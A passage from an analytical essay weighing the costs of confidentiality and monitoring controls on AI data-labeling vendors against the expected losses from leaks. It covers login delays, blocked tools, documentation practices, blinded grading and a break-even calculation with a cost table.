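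Clients who had used both open platforms and managed vendors told Miceli and Posada that the vendors' data was better, citing stable teams and direct contact with project managers. This suggests that communication improves quality, but vendors also charge more and specialize in particular kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't show by how much. A lab can't reply personally to thousands of people, but it could put one person who knows the project's purpose in each compartment. This would reveal little extra information if that person already writes or checks the guidelines.

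### Logins, slow screens and blocked tools

Logging in to a virtual desktop takes little time. A study by ControlUp, which sells monitoring software, found an average wait of 31.9 seconds and a median of 23, according to TechTarget's *Logon times play key role in virtual desktop UX monitoring*. At the average wait, someone who works 20 hours over five days and signs in once a day loses 0.2% of their time. If the session closes whenever they stop to think for 15 minutes, and they sign in four times a day, they lose 0.9%. Face checks and one-time codes would add to the loss.

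The delay between a worker's action and the screen updating can matter more. Dell Technologies' *End-user latency* reports tests in which the average delay more than doubled on a very poor connection compared with an office network. The average stayed well below half a second on standard to good connections, but some delays exceeded two seconds as connections got worse. Dell sells the equipment for such systems, and the figures measure delay, not how much work people finished.

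How much output a worker loses depends on how often they wait for the screen. If someone drawing boxes around cars waits an extra 0.2 seconds 600 times an hour, they lose 120 seconds, or 3.3% of the hour. A lawyer who pauses to think between sentences might wait 60 times and lose 0.3%. Delays also make it harder to place a box accurately, so image labelers may make more mistakes, while the lawyer would probably mostly be irritated. Results from simpler work should therefore overstate how much delays affect experts.

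Blocking tools probably hurts experts more than image labelers. An image labeler mostly needs the image and the instructions, but an expert may need a legal database, a calculator, a reference book or their own notes. If a geophysicist looks something up six times an hour and the locked workspace adds a minute each time, they lose 10% of their output. They might also skip the lookup and rely on memory, which would reduce accuracy instead of speed. There seems to be no good measurement of this, but Xu and Malkin found that quality dropped when they blocked copy and paste, which is some reason to worry.

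### Experts who decline the terms

An expert with other offers can refuse a contract that bans them from naming the client or requires monitoring software on their own computer. No study seems to have measured how many do. The nearest evidence is from the market for scientists. As Chandler and Kapelner summarize it, Stern (2004) compared the job offers that recent Ph.D. graduates received and found that they wanted higher pay to accept private research jobs, which gave them less intellectual freedom, recognition and contact with other scientists.

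An expert may give up recognition more readily for an eight-week data project than for ten years of a career. But even a small pay premium for secrecy is expensive. If it added 5% to a vendor's payroll of $1 million a week, it would cost $50,000 a week, as much as a 5% slowdown.

A vendor that doesn't raise its pay may still fill the project, but with different people. Katya signed her contract at once because she was short of money and needed somewhere to live. Someone with a secure job and a good reputation has less reason to accept the same terms, and may be the expert the lab wanted. The vendor won't see this loss in its output figures, because people who decline produce no work to compare. It could ask them why they declined, and offer a random half of new candidates a contract that lets them describe the work on a résumé.

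### Records that nobody can use later

Secrecy can also make data less useful after the project ends. Suppose a lab buys 50,000 ratings over six months and changes its rule on medical advice in the fourth month. If each rating is labeled with the version of the guidelines the worker followed, the lab can find and replace those made under the old rule. Without that record, it has to recheck every rating on medical advice or train on ratings that follow conflicting rules.

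*Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-and-a-half-year study of records at Alamo and at a Bulgarian vendor it calls Action Data, with 33 interviews and five workshops. Action Data had built a database of all its past projects but kept it from its workers because clients considered some of the contents confidential. Alamo's managers either restricted access to project pages or left out so much detail that the pages became superficial. Workers found it hard to correct the records because they couldn't see enough of them.

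In one exercise, clients from a Nordic university pretended to be labelers and listed what they would need to know. They asked about label types, difficult cases and precision. The real labelers added questions the clients had missed, about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or upset the people labeling it. Workers at both vendors also wanted to know what product the data would train and to have a dated history of changes to the instructions. The vendors helped decide who took part, so these workers may not represent all their colleagues.

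Better records also take time. An Alamo team leader said his team had gone from documenting nothing to documenting everything, with new documents and guidelines arriving constantly. Some of his colleagues didn't know they could read the pages about other projects. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), an earlier study of image annotation, also expects vendors and clients to resist documentation because of the time it takes. But it argues that documentation makes decisions easier to trace between companies. For example, it suggests recording who settled disagreements between annotators.

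Outsiders get even less information. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) compares what labs have published about their annotators. For its 2022 research, Anthropic gave the workers' ages, education and ethnicity and explained how it chose them. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it described only the general kinds of work and said that outside platforms managed the workers. An outside researcher who finds a strange bias in a model therefore can't check whether the choice of workers might explain it. The lab's own staff may still be able to, since a lab may keep much better records than it publishes.

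A vendor can keep detailed records without breaching confidentiality. It can store the guideline version, the date and a worker number with each answer, and keep the list linking numbers to names separately. If it later discovers that a worker was cheating, it can remove that person's answers without telling the lab who they are.

### When it helps to know less

Hiding information can also improve data. Medical researchers often don't tell patients or doctors who is getting the real drug, because people who know may see the improvement they expect. Similarly, a grader who knows that one of two answers comes from a lab's new model could favor that answer. Even Chandler and Kapelner hid their experiment from the workers in it, who might have behaved differently if they had known.

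Two studies show how to hide only the information that might bias people. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), eight research assistants checked AI systems' judgments without seeing what the AI had decided or which experimental condition an item came from. For some tasks they saw a correct profile of the user, because they needed it to judge the item. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators judged whether an AI agent's response leaked sensitive information. They saw an analysis of the case only after committing to an answer, and could then correct anything they had overlooked. Both studies illustrate good practice, but neither measured its benefit by comparing the method with an open one.

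A lab can likewise tell graders in its own projects that the answers are for hospital pharmacists while hiding which model wrote each one and which model it hopes will win. This argument supports hiding the client's name from workers who compare that client's model with a rival's, but not from someone who writes chemistry questions. It rarely justifies hiding what the data is for.

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) acknowledges that confidentiality rules may include training and instructions that make the work more manageable, but maintains that NDAs still restrict what moderators can say in public.

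Monitoring may recover part of its cost by deterring fraud. If 5% of the hours on a $1 million weekly payroll are fake and monitoring prevents half of them, the vendor saves $25,000 a week. Insightful's own figure for Mercor implies a much larger saving, but no independent estimate seems to exist. Monitoring also brings legal risk. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries on October 27 over tracking and identity checks at Outlier. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

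### The break-even point

These costs make sense only if the control prevents a large enough loss. A project with 1,000 workers who each work 20 hours a week at $50 an hour costs $1 million a week. A control that slows everyone by 5% therefore wastes $50,000 of work a week. If a leak would cost the lab L dollars, and the control costs c dollars a week, the control breaks even when it cuts the weekly chance of a leak by

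c / L.

A control that costs $50,000 a week breaks even if it lowers the weekly chance of a $10 million leak by 0.5 percentage points (50,000 / 10,000,000). This means preventing an average of one such leak every 200 weeks, or roughly every four years.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss and on whether quality falls too. In the third row of the table, 5% of finished work is unusable, and the lab notices and discards it. In the last row, the lab doesn't notice, and each bad item costs it three times what it paid, for example because the item causes a fault in a model that somebody has to trace.

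| Effect of the control | Weekly cost | Cut needed if a leak costs $1 million | If $10 million | If $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% slower | $10,000 | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 5% slower | $50,000 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 5% slower, 5% of work discarded | $97,500 | 9.8 points | 0.98 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% slower, 5% of work bad but unnoticed | $192,500 | 19 points | 1.9 points | 0.19 points |

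In the earlier example of a project with 1,000 workers, the chance of at least one leak was 63%, or about 3.8% a week over 26 weeks. Cutting the weekly chance by 0.5 points means preventing roughly one leak in eight, which a virtual desktop might well do. If a leak costs only $1 million, the control would have to cut the weekly chance by 5 points, which even a perfect control couldn't do because the chance is only 3.8% to begin with.

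The case is weaker with Grimes's estimates. At his highest rate, a group of 1,000 people has a 22% chance of a leak in a year, or about 0.48% a week. If a leak costs $10 million, even a control that stopped every leak would save slightly less than a 5% slowdown costs. The true risk in data work may well be higher, but these figures show that an inconvenient control can easily cost more than it saves.

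Some controls make leaks smaller instead of rarer. The general test is whether

p₀L₀ − p₁L₁ > c,

where p₀ and L₀ are the weekly chance and cost of a leak without the control, and p₁ and L₁ are the same with it. If dividing a project leaves the chance at 1% a week but reduces the loss from $10 million to $4 million, it saves an expected $60,000 a week. That would cover a 5% slowdown, but not the slowdown and a 5% loss of usable work together.

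If the vendor pays by the task, it may not notice the slowdown. A worker who earned $50 an hour and now finishes 5% fewer tasks earns $47.50, so 1,000 workers together lose the same $50,000. The cost then appears only later, when workers leave or ask for better rates. To estimate costs accurately, a lab should include this loss from the start, along with the spare staff that separate pools need and any repeated labeling.

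The slowdown is the easiest number in the calculation to measure. A vendor could put a random 500 of its 1,000 workers on the virtual desktop for a week and leave the rest on the browser tool. If output per hour typically varies between workers by 30% of the average, the comparison would detect a 5% slowdown about three times in four. It would detect it more often if it used each worker's change in output from the week before. Hidden questions with known answers could show whether errors had risen. For rubrics and other work without a single right answer, reviewers could compare samples from both groups without knowing which workspace each came from.

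A control's effect on the chance of a leak is much harder to measure. If a control halves that chance from 1% to 0.5% a week, the vendor would expect one leak every four years instead of every two, and most projects end long before that. A lab has to estimate the effect from similar incidents and its own tests, then check whether the control would still be worth having if the estimate were several times too high.
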